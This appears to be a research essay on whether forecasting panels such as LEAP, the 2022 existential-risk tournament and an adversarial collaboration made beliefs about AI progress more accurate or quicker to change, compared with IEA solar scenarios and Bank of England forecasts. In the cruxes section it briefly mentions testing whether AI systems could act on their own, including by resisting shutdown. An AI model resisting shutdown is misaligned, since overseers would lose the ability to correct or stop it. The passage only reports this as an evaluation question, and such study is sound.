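The institute launched LEAP, a standing panel, in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

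Participants receive five or six questions about once a month and explain their answers in writing. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Participants can change their answers for a short time after a survey opens, and can compare them with others' when the institute reports the results. Murphy and colleagues don't describe any step within a survey where participants discuss their answers and then make a second estimate, so LEAP gathers independent opinions well but gives participants less chance to learn from each other than Delphi or IDEA does.

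People who join a panel may differ from those who decline. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those the institute had invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The institute weights the answers to correct for such differences, and this hardly changed the results. But several panelists skip questions on which they have inside knowledge, so the estimate sometimes leaves out the best-informed people, and weighting can't replace the missing information.

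LEAP surveys its members every month but plans to repeat each recurring question only once a year, which is long enough for time horizons to grow several-fold. The institute can add questions when something unexpected happens, but there are no earlier answers to compare the new responses with.

The first repeat came sooner than planned, in April and May 2026, nine months after the first survey. The institute again asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part both times. Comparing the same people matters because the number of experts completing the survey had fallen by 23% between the first and second surveys alone. If those who left had expected slow progress, the panel's average would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

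### When a share of votes became a probability

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. When Murphy and colleagues released their paper in November 2025, it stated that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

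These are different quantities. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

The institute scores such answers by squared error, so 26% is her best answer. But if she names the most likely share, she will say 10%. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress. Others can't infer that probability from an answer of 26%, because a panelist who is certain that the panel will split 26 to 74 would give the same answer.

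The institute chose this roundabout wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes and score a forecast of them. LEAP has similar methods for other outcomes that lack good data. It may ask panelists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value, or score a forecaster by comparing her answers with other people's. These methods make scoring possible, but only by assuming that the panel's later judgment is a good guide to the truth.

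Readers on an online forum noticed the problem, and by early December the institute had corrected its paper and its own post there. It now wrote that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would say the world most closely matched the rapid scenario. Correcting the description could not fix answers from forecasters who had misread the question. One superforecaster said he had, and others may have too. The institute had already left out another question, about AI in schools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

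A governance body could avoid this by asking two separate questions, one directly for the probability of rapid progress and one for a forecast it can score. In 2026 LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question is still about the panel's opinion, but it has a yes-or-no answer, so people who respond with a percentage are at least giving a probability.

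### Forecasting platforms for governments

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly called INFER, collects forecasts on science, technology and security for US policymakers. Its staff help officials break a broad concern into narrower questions that events can settle. For example, a worry about losing the lead in AI might become questions about chip exports, model releases and test scores over the next year. Members of the public and a smaller group of experienced forecasters then answer these questions.

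The UK's Cosmic Bazaar, launched in 2020, is an internal government platform where officials from different departments make forecasts, mainly about international affairs. A junior analyst can record a different forecast from her director's. Outsiders can't follow the forecasts, so they can't check how quickly officials revise their views of AI.

A forecast on either platform is not an official position. A department may receive an excellent estimate without changing its plans, and US intelligence agencies ran crowd forecasts for years without making them routine. Sarma and colleagues think governments would use forecasts more if the questions were conditional, such as how AI capability would develop under different levels of investment. They expect that combining forecasts with planning will usually require direction from senior officials.

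In 2026, LEAP asked experts conditional questions about how much money people in the United States would report losing to cybercrime if AI progress was slow or rapid. The median expert's forecasts for 2031 were $46 billion and $70 billion, respectively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A police department could use these forecasts to judge how much its budget depends on its view of AI. It should not treat the whole $24 billion difference as the effect of faster AI, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways too, such as having more business online.

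### What can the public contribute?

LEAP's 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions as its experts, for $8 per survey. The institute drew most of them from people who had been especially engaged in its earlier studies. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree, and weighted the answers to match the US population. These steps correct for age, income, education and party, but not for members' greater enjoyment of long surveys.

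Public participation may make forecasts more accurate, because people know things about their own lives that a computer scientist may not, such as whether their colleagues really use AI or whether a friend talks to a chatbot every evening. They have no such advantage on time horizons. In the 2026 survey, the median member of the public expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours in 2037, and the median expert expected it by 2030. The institute had checked earlier whether careless or poor forecasters explained the public's views, and found only weak links between people's past accuracy and how much progress they predicted.

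Public participation can also show what people value. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The two groups may expect different outcomes, or the public may expect the same outcomes as experts but like them less. A probability can't show which explanation is right, so a body that wants to know people's values has to ask about them directly, as GO-Science did when it had members of the public rank their priorities.

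A third aim is legitimacy, since people may accept a decision more readily if those it affects had a say in it. A paid survey does little for legitimacy unless officials explain how they used the answers. The public's views belong in the decision about how much risk to accept, which a body can make without changing its forecast of AI capabilities. A body should not average the public's forecasts with the experts' to gain legitimacy. Giving the two medians equal weight would move the expected date for the 8-hour horizon from 2030 to about 2033, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

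## Has participatory forecasting made beliefs about AI more accurate or quicker to change?

Forecasting panels have begun to build a record on AI. Some of their questions now have answers, and several studies collected the same people's estimates before and after a discussion, or months apart. We can learn more from this record about how accurate the forecasts are than about how quickly beliefs change.

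### A tournament held before ChatGPT

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

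Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four were about results that AI systems had achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to those results.

| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
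|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on much the same advances in language models, so anyone who underestimated those advances would be wrong about all of them. The table is therefore good evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI, but weaker evidence of a general lack of forecasting skill.

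The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. An organiser who assumed that forecasters are too cautious about technology and adjusted all their forecasts towards faster progress would have made the climate forecasts worse.

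The tournament also tested forecasts that participants could not update after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many participants had probably changed their minds by the time AI systems reached olympiad gold in July 2025, but the tournament had no later round to record their new forecasts. A governance body that made a forecast once and never updated it would also have no record of how its beliefs had changed.

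### Forecasters and simple rules

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

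The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. But AI test scores rose more than almost anyone in the tournament expected, so assuming no change would have predicted them very badly. The overall result therefore does not show that extending a trend would beat a panel on questions about AI.

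A panel can still use the trend to check its forecasts. If its median forecast for a time horizon is 20 hours and the current trend would give 40, members should be able to explain why they expect a slowdown. If nobody can, they may have failed to extrapolate the doubling.

The comparison with the public does not show that taking part in a tournament made anyone more accurate, because the public sample also made forecasts and the superforecasters had qualified by being accurate in earlier tournaments. The median's better result shows that combining forecasts helps, but a body can combine forecasts without holding any discussion. Discussion adds to this benefit only if people learn from each other, and the tournament was disappointing in that respect.

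### Months of argument and little agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months, although the organisers had hoped they would and both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about the long-term danger from AI.

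Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when no outcome will prove them wrong in their lifetimes. The forecasts fit this explanation. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

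In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and much more time. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts in the field who were concerned about it. The two groups worked together for eight weeks in an adversarial collaboration, reading, forecasting and talking to each other online. The researchers published the results in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

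| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three might have made the same revision without the discussions.

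Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. The researchers found that the two sides started from different worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought of cases in which a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrived and drove others to extinction. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

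The groups agreed more closely about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave these a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group gave 40%. The researchers had chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, so an ordinary committee might find it easier to agree.

### Would better evidence about capability settle the argument?

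The participants in the adversarial collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. Most would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could operate on their own, including by resisting attempts to shut them down.

A crux can matter a great deal to one person. The researchers give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain crux has a 20% chance of turning out "yes". If it does, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because

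0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

A question whose answer would change one person's forecast may not reduce the disagreement between two people. For the median pair of participants, the answer to the METR question was expected to narrow a disagreement of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so about 95% of the disagreement would remain even after everyone knew whether AI had this dangerous capability.

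Two people can agree about what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether those systems will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The study's main result, the lack of convergence on risk, is therefore poor evidence that a scientific panel would also fail to converge on a capability trend, for which there are frequent new measurements. The UN panel could reasonably expect its members to agree on a doubling time sooner than on a probability of extinction.

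Researchers in other fields who have worked with their opponents also report mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed participants and found that about 34% said they or their adversary had updated a belief, while 24% reported no change. Another 41% gave answers the survey classed as complicated, often because each side had learned when its own theory held and when the other's did.

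### A three-hour workshop

Few governance bodies could ask their members for 80 hours, so a shorter exercise is a more realistic test. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such a system was first developed in the United States by the end of 2035.

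The workshop followed the IDEA protocol. Participants made private estimates, then saw each other's forecasts and data on 35 earlier American innovations before the group discussion. In the data, the government had led 23% of AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects, and 78% of megaprojects.

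The participants' final estimates averaged 34% and were closely related to their first ones, with an R² of 0.9. The workshop's organisers concluded that the discussion had mostly not moved people far from their initial beliefs.

R² is an incomplete measure of how much participants changed their estimates, however. It shows how well a straight line through the first estimates predicts the final ones, so it would have been exactly 1 if all 11 had raised their estimates by 15 points. There was some movement in the same direction, since eight of the 11 wrote that the historical data had led them to raise their estimate. The organisers describe the changes as fairly small on average, which is more informative than the R².

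The historical data had more visible influence than the discussion, though their effects can't be separated completely because participants saw the data and each other's forecasts at the same stage. The five historical percentages average 52%, and participants moved only part of the way towards that figure, finishing at 34%. This may have been sensible, since several participants argued that the technology could arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had organised a project.

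The average width of participants' 90% confidence intervals hardly changed, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. But the two participants with the lowest final estimates became much less certain. One widened their range from 2–16% to 0–35%, and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%. For a body that plans for several outcomes, this could be the most valuable change in the workshop, and it isn't visible in the central estimates alone.

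Some apparent changes of mind were corrections of earlier mistakes. Participants were also asked whether the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led one. Several at first overlooked the "if", so their early answers were invalid and they later corrected them. Counting every new number as a revised belief would have overstated what the workshop achieved.

Nobody can score these forecasts until a tenfold system exists or 2035 ends. Like the adversarial collaboration, the workshop therefore provides evidence about whether people's beliefs changed, but not about whether they became more accurate. The workshop also concerned a policy decision rather than a capability trend.

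### Nine months on a standing panel

LEAP provides better evidence about how beliefs change over time. This evidence comes from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the panel's question about AI's effect on society by 2040 twice, first in summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is the technology of an epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the weighted average is that person's expected level.

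| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.20 is larger than it looks. A panelist's forecast changes by that much if they move 20 percentage points of probability from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

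The gap between experts and superforecasters also fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The two groups converged more in nine months of following the news than the two sides of the 2022 tournament did in four months of argument. This suggests that events do more than debate to bring forecasters together, though the comparison is imperfect because the panel was asked about AI's impact and the tournament about catastrophe, and the panelists could also read reports of each other's forecasts. Members of the public started lowest and moved least, so their distance from the experts grew.

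### Did the panel move too little?

The averages hide differences in how individual participants changed their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Staying within one level does not necessarily mean that a participant ignored nine months of rapid progress.

For a question about 2040, though, most of the relevant evidence does not exist yet. A panelist who had expected AI to advance quickly in 2025 and 2026 had no reason to revise her forecast when it did. AI's effect on society will also depend on how businesses use it and what governments allow, and the tests that models passed in those months provided little information about either.

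The link between movement and uncertainty that Augenblick and Rabin used gives a rough idea of how much revision to expect. For a quantity, the average squared revision should equal the fall in variance. Suppose a panelist's uncertainty about 2040 has a standard deviation of one level, so its variance is 1, and suppose it shrinks at an even pace until the end of that year. Nine months is about a twentieth of the period, so

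expected squared revision ≈ 1 × 0.05 = 0.05

typical revision ≈ √0.05 ≈ 0.22 levels.

The experts' average change of 0.20 is almost exactly this size, and the superforecasters' is somewhat larger, so by this standard the panel did not underreact on average.

The individual answers look more like overreaction. Since 26% of participants moved by more than one level, the average squared revision must have been above 0.26 even if nobody else moved. That is at least five times the expected amount. If the typical panelist was twice as uncertain as I assumed, the expected figure would still be only 0.2.

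People reading the same news made large revisions in both directions, which suggests that many of them gave a hasty answer on at least one of the two occasions, although those nine months may also have been exceptionally informative. The errors partly cancelled out in the average. They would cancel out less in a governance body of 20 members than in a panel of 264, so the body should ask members who make a large revision to explain it.

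Sarma and colleagues suggest that a new forecast date may also reflect habit more than evidence, because experts have historically tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. In spring 2026, the median expert in LEAP's survey gave a date of 2050, 24 years ahead, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. LEAP can test for this habit by asking again. If the median in 2030 is 2054, and nothing has happened in the meantime to suggest a delay, the experts are probably adding a customary number of years to the current date instead of estimating when AGI will arrive.

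### Short-range forecasts that events overtook

Questions about the near future are a clearer test, and the panel was too cautious on two of them. In the spring 2026 survey, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The record was then 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

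Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings. Over the 8.4 months from the survey's opening to the end of the year, this implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate from March 2025. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. The experts' median is what one would expect if they were still using the old rate, though they may have had other reasons for a low number, such as doubts about whether METR could measure longer horizons.

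The other miss came a few months earlier. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

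However, this test was very small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that it had 15 problems and that each of the four leading models had solved only one when the panel was asked. GPT-5.2 later solved five, while the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two. A difference of three problems is weaker evidence about the overall trend than the jump from 14% to 33% makes it seem. Forecasts also varied widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so some panel members will have been much less surprised than the median suggests.

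The errors in these cases and in the 2022 tournament were all in the same direction, as one would expect from forecasters who adjust too little. But the institute chose to highlight these cases because they were surprising. Determining whether the panel is generally too cautious would require scoring all its resolved questions, including those on which progress was slower than expected.

Later surveys have so far added little evidence about how panelists revise their beliefs. Two of the panel's reports cover surveys that ran until July 2026, one on major risks and the other, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on possible benefits. Neither compares the panelists' answers with earlier ones.

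### Forecasters who expected too much

AI Futures, a small group of forecasters, overestimated the pace of AI progress in its detailed scenario *AI 2027*, by its own assessment. In mid-2026, the group judged that AI had advanced at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. A government that had relied on this scenario would have needed to expect slower progress, the opposite of the correction needed for LEAP's medians, which underestimated it.

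The group nevertheless moved its dates slightly earlier in the same update. It mainly forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. Its forecasters previously estimated this date from METR's time horizons. They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and they also use the companies' revenue. One forecaster got nearly the same answer from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident.

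It is difficult to tell how much of the change was a response to evidence. The forecasters also decided that their dates should assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They had not been clear about this before, though some had already assumed it. Anyone who had allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without learning anything new about AI.

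The group's method of checking its forecasts is still worth copying. Its members wrote down a dated sequence of events, waited, measured how actual progress compared with the predicted pace, and adjusted their next forecast. GO-Science could do the same with the turning points in its scenarios.

### Small steps and milder opinions

Research on forecasting in general is more encouraging. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that the most accurate participants in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament tended to revise their forecasts often and in small steps. LEAP's panelists won't be able to do this on its recurring questions, which it plans to repeat once a year, and neither can a scientific panel that revises its position only in an annual report.

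But taking small steps would not necessarily make a committee more accurate. Someone whose first forecast is close to the truth needs only small corrections, so small steps may be as much a result of skill as a cause of it. Steps can also be too small. When AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7, an official who revised their own estimate by a few days at a time would have been planning with the wrong rate for a long time.

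Forecasting may also make people less extreme. The columnist Tim Harford reports in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* that Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. This could help a divided committee discuss evidence calmly, but its members may still disagree on a probability, as participants in the 2022 tournament did. A moderate view of AI progress is also not always accurate, as when the superforecasters gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, a cautious forecast by most people's standards.

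### Why none of this shows a shorter lag

As with scenario exercises, a change in participants' beliefs shows that forecasting shortened the lag only if similar people who did not take part changed their minds later. None of these studies has such a comparison group, because everyone in the tournament, the adversarial collaboration, the workshop and LEAP made forecasts, including LEAP's sample of the public. Nobody knows, therefore, what the 264 panelists would have believed if they had never joined.

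Comparing the panelists with ordinary officials would tend to make forecasting look more effective than it is. People who agree to answer monthly questions about AI probably follow the subject closely and would hear about new results early even if they made no forecasts.

LEAP also can't show when its members changed their minds between the two surveys. A panelist who became convinced in September 2025 and one who became convinced seven months later would give the same pair of answers. Measuring a lag of a few months requires surveying panelists at least every month or two.

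Forecasting could even slow revision. A member whose name is attached to a probability may start to defend it. Participants in the 2022 tournament seem to have done something similar, looking for evidence that confirmed their views. Keeping estimates private and scoring them regularly should reduce this danger, but the studies on AI have not measured it.

AI systems may soon make forecasts much quicker to revise. Harford's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI forecaster and 62.8 for ordinary people. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) recounts that LEAP had asked superforecasters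 only a few months earlier when AI would beat them on this test. Parity does not settle that question, because AI would have to score higher than the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard the institute introduced in September, on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks. It is meant to track changes in near real time. A similar dashboard for capability trends could give a regulator a new estimate within hours of a METR update, whereas a panel of experts might need a month. But the regulator's staff would not have stated or revised any probabilities themselves, so the regulator would lose whatever people learn by making forecasts. Its officials would still have to notice the new estimate, decide whether to trust an AI system's judgment about AI, and change the agency's official position.

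## Have bodies that repeat such exercises for years become quicker to revise?

No AI governance body has been forecasting for long enough to show whether practice makes it quicker to revise its beliefs, but some older institutions have. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has published scenarios for solar power since the 1990s, the Bank of England forecasts inflation four times a year, and US intelligence agencies ran crowd forecasts for a decade.

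### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The IEA is an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on energy. The scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook* show how energy supply and demand might develop over several decades. According to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), an examination of the editions since 1993 found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated the growth of renewable energy, especially solar.

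Two editions show roughly how large the errors were. The figures for 2010 come from DW, a German broadcaster, and the projection for 2018 comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). For comparison with that projection, PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* gives an estimate that the research firm BloombergNEF made in 2021. Solar capacity is in gigawatts (GW).

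| Edition | What its scenario expected | Later figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Less than 10 GW of new solar a year | 98.9 GW added in 2017 | DW |
| 2010 | About 85 GW in total by 2017 | About 400 GW | DW |
| 2018 | Yearly additions fall to 90 GW by 2035 | 160 to 209 GW expected for 2021 | pv magazine, PV Tech |

The 2018 edition's main scenario thus had the world installing less solar in 2035 than it already had in 2017.

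The agency did revise its belief about the level of solar power every year, but not its belief about the rate. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each edition raised the starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed that yearly additions would stay at about that level.

A hypothetical example shows why this never corrects the error. Suppose the world adds 100 GW of solar in 2025, annual additions grow by 30% a year, and every edition assumes that this growth will stop. Additions in 2030 would then be 371 GW.

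| Edition | Additions expected in 2030 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 GW | 73% |
| 2026 | 130 GW | 65% |
| 2027 | 169 GW | 54% |
| 2028 | 220 GW | 41% |
| 2029 | 286 GW | 23% |

The forecast for 2030 improves only because 2030 is getting closer. Each edition's forecast for five years ahead is too low by the same factor, 1.3^5 ≈ 3.7. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test would detect this as underreaction, because every upward revision still leaves the forecast too low.

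### Why the solar scenarios were too low

One explanation is that the main scenario in the 2018 edition counted only policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so it left out any solar power that resulted from later subsidies and targets.

Cost assumptions may have made the error worse. Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers produce more of them, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses this relationship to forecast their price. A model that assumes too little growth will therefore also overestimate prices, which makes slow growth look reasonable. Suppose each doubling of total capacity cuts the price by 20%. Since 400 GW is about 2.2 doublings above 85 GW, panels would be about 39% cheaper than the 2010 scenario implied.

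The same paper notes that the IEA and other modellers also generally assumed solar's growth would slow because the sun doesn't always shine and storing electricity is difficult. These problems are real, but they matter most once solar supplies a large share of electricity. In 2014 it supplied about 0.22% of the world's energy, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).

Extending the long-run trend would not have fixed the IEA's much-too-low scenarios, because the trend was much too high. The 2015 paper calculated that if solar kept growing at its historical rate of 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027, though this was meant only to show that large contributions were possible. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) describes solar as still behind nuclear, wind, hydro, gas and coal.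 With five sources ahead of it, solar produced less than a sixth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use.

### "It's not a forecast"

A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) summed up the agency's defence as "it's not a forecast and any error you find must be attributed to that". The defence is partly fair, because a scenario based on current policies can be right about where those policies lead even if governments then adopt better ones.

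However, the scenarios that assumed more ambitious policies were also too low, so policy can't be the whole explanation. People also use the scenarios as if they were forecasts. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* points out that researchers often use them to calibrate other energy models, so one agency's error can spread to studies that look independent.

The agency could test its defence by rerunning an old model with the policies governments actually adopted. If the result matched the real growth of solar, the model was sound and policy explained the error. Outsiders can't easily run this test because, as the same critic complained, they can't see how the model works.

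Other forecasters also underestimated new solar capacity. In 2019, BloombergNEF expected 124–157 GW of new solar in 2021, and by 2021 it had raised this to 160–209 GW. The firm could not defend its earlier forecast by saying that it was only describing scenarios. The whole field therefore shared some of the IEA's error, although BloombergNEF never expected the steady decline in the IEA's 2018 scenario.

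The IEA eventually made much larger revisions. According to pv magazine USA, the agency began to take solar seriously in the 2019 edition of its *World Energy Outlook*. In a separate series of forecasts, it raised its outlook for renewables by 76% in two years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. In the 2024 *World Energy Outlook*, solar quadruples by 2030 and becomes the largest source of electricity by 2033.

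Outsiders had criticised the agency for years before this correction. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, for example, covered a campaign group that called the agency's projections misleading. The critics may have helped bring about the correction, but solar's growth had also become much harder to overlook. One large correction doesn't show that the agency will notice the next change sooner.

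### The Bank of England's forecast errors

The Bank of England's governing board commissioned a review of its forecasting in July 2023 from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, after inflation had risen far above what the Bank expected. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank with other central banks. The table shows the typical error of inflation forecasts one year ahead, measured as the root mean squared error in percentage points.

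| Period | Bank of England | Five other central banks |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 0.64 | 0.38 to 1.02 |
| January 2020 to March 2021 | 1.02 | 0.46 to 1.30 |
| April 2021 to September 2023 | 4.60 | 3.07 to 5.01 |

The Bank's typical error grew about sevenfold, but the Bank stayed in the middle of the group of central banks. Bernanke concluded that global shocks, such as the pandemic and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, caused most of the errors. Someone who looked only at the Bank's record might have blamed its forecasters for a problem that all central banks had.

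He did find habits that could make the Bank slow to revise. Its staff made each forecast by slightly adjusting the previous one, which resembles anchoring. He thought this might delay recognition of important changes in the economy, but he did not measure how long any delay lasted. Old software also made it hard to produce alternative scenarios or use past errors to improve the models. Staff were too busy with the current forecast to keep up with maintenance, showing that repeating an exercise can leave too little time to learn from it.

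Bernanke recommended that staff regularly identify large errors and their causes, and that the Bank publish selected scenarios with its main forecast. Some of this advice was similar to what David Stockton, another former Federal Reserve official, had given in his 2012 review of the Bank's forecasts, and the Bank still needed it twelve years later. In the Bank of England's *Review of the Monetary Policy*, Stockton judged the process fundamentally sound but pointed out weaknesses. Professional Adviser's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability* reports that he criticised the lack of systematic, quantitative analysis of errors and wanted a fuller explanation of why they persisted.

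### What the Bank changed

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, used to publish a forecast that represented its "best collective judgement". It now publishes one that a majority of members consider a reasonable baseline, so the forecast can change with less consensus among members. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) presents scenarios alongside this forecast.

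The Bank of England also began publishing a formal evaluation of its record. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) covers forecasts from February 2015 to August 2025. For each forecast, staff compared the Bank's errors with those of simple statistical models that used only the data available at the time. None of the models would have done better overall. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks.

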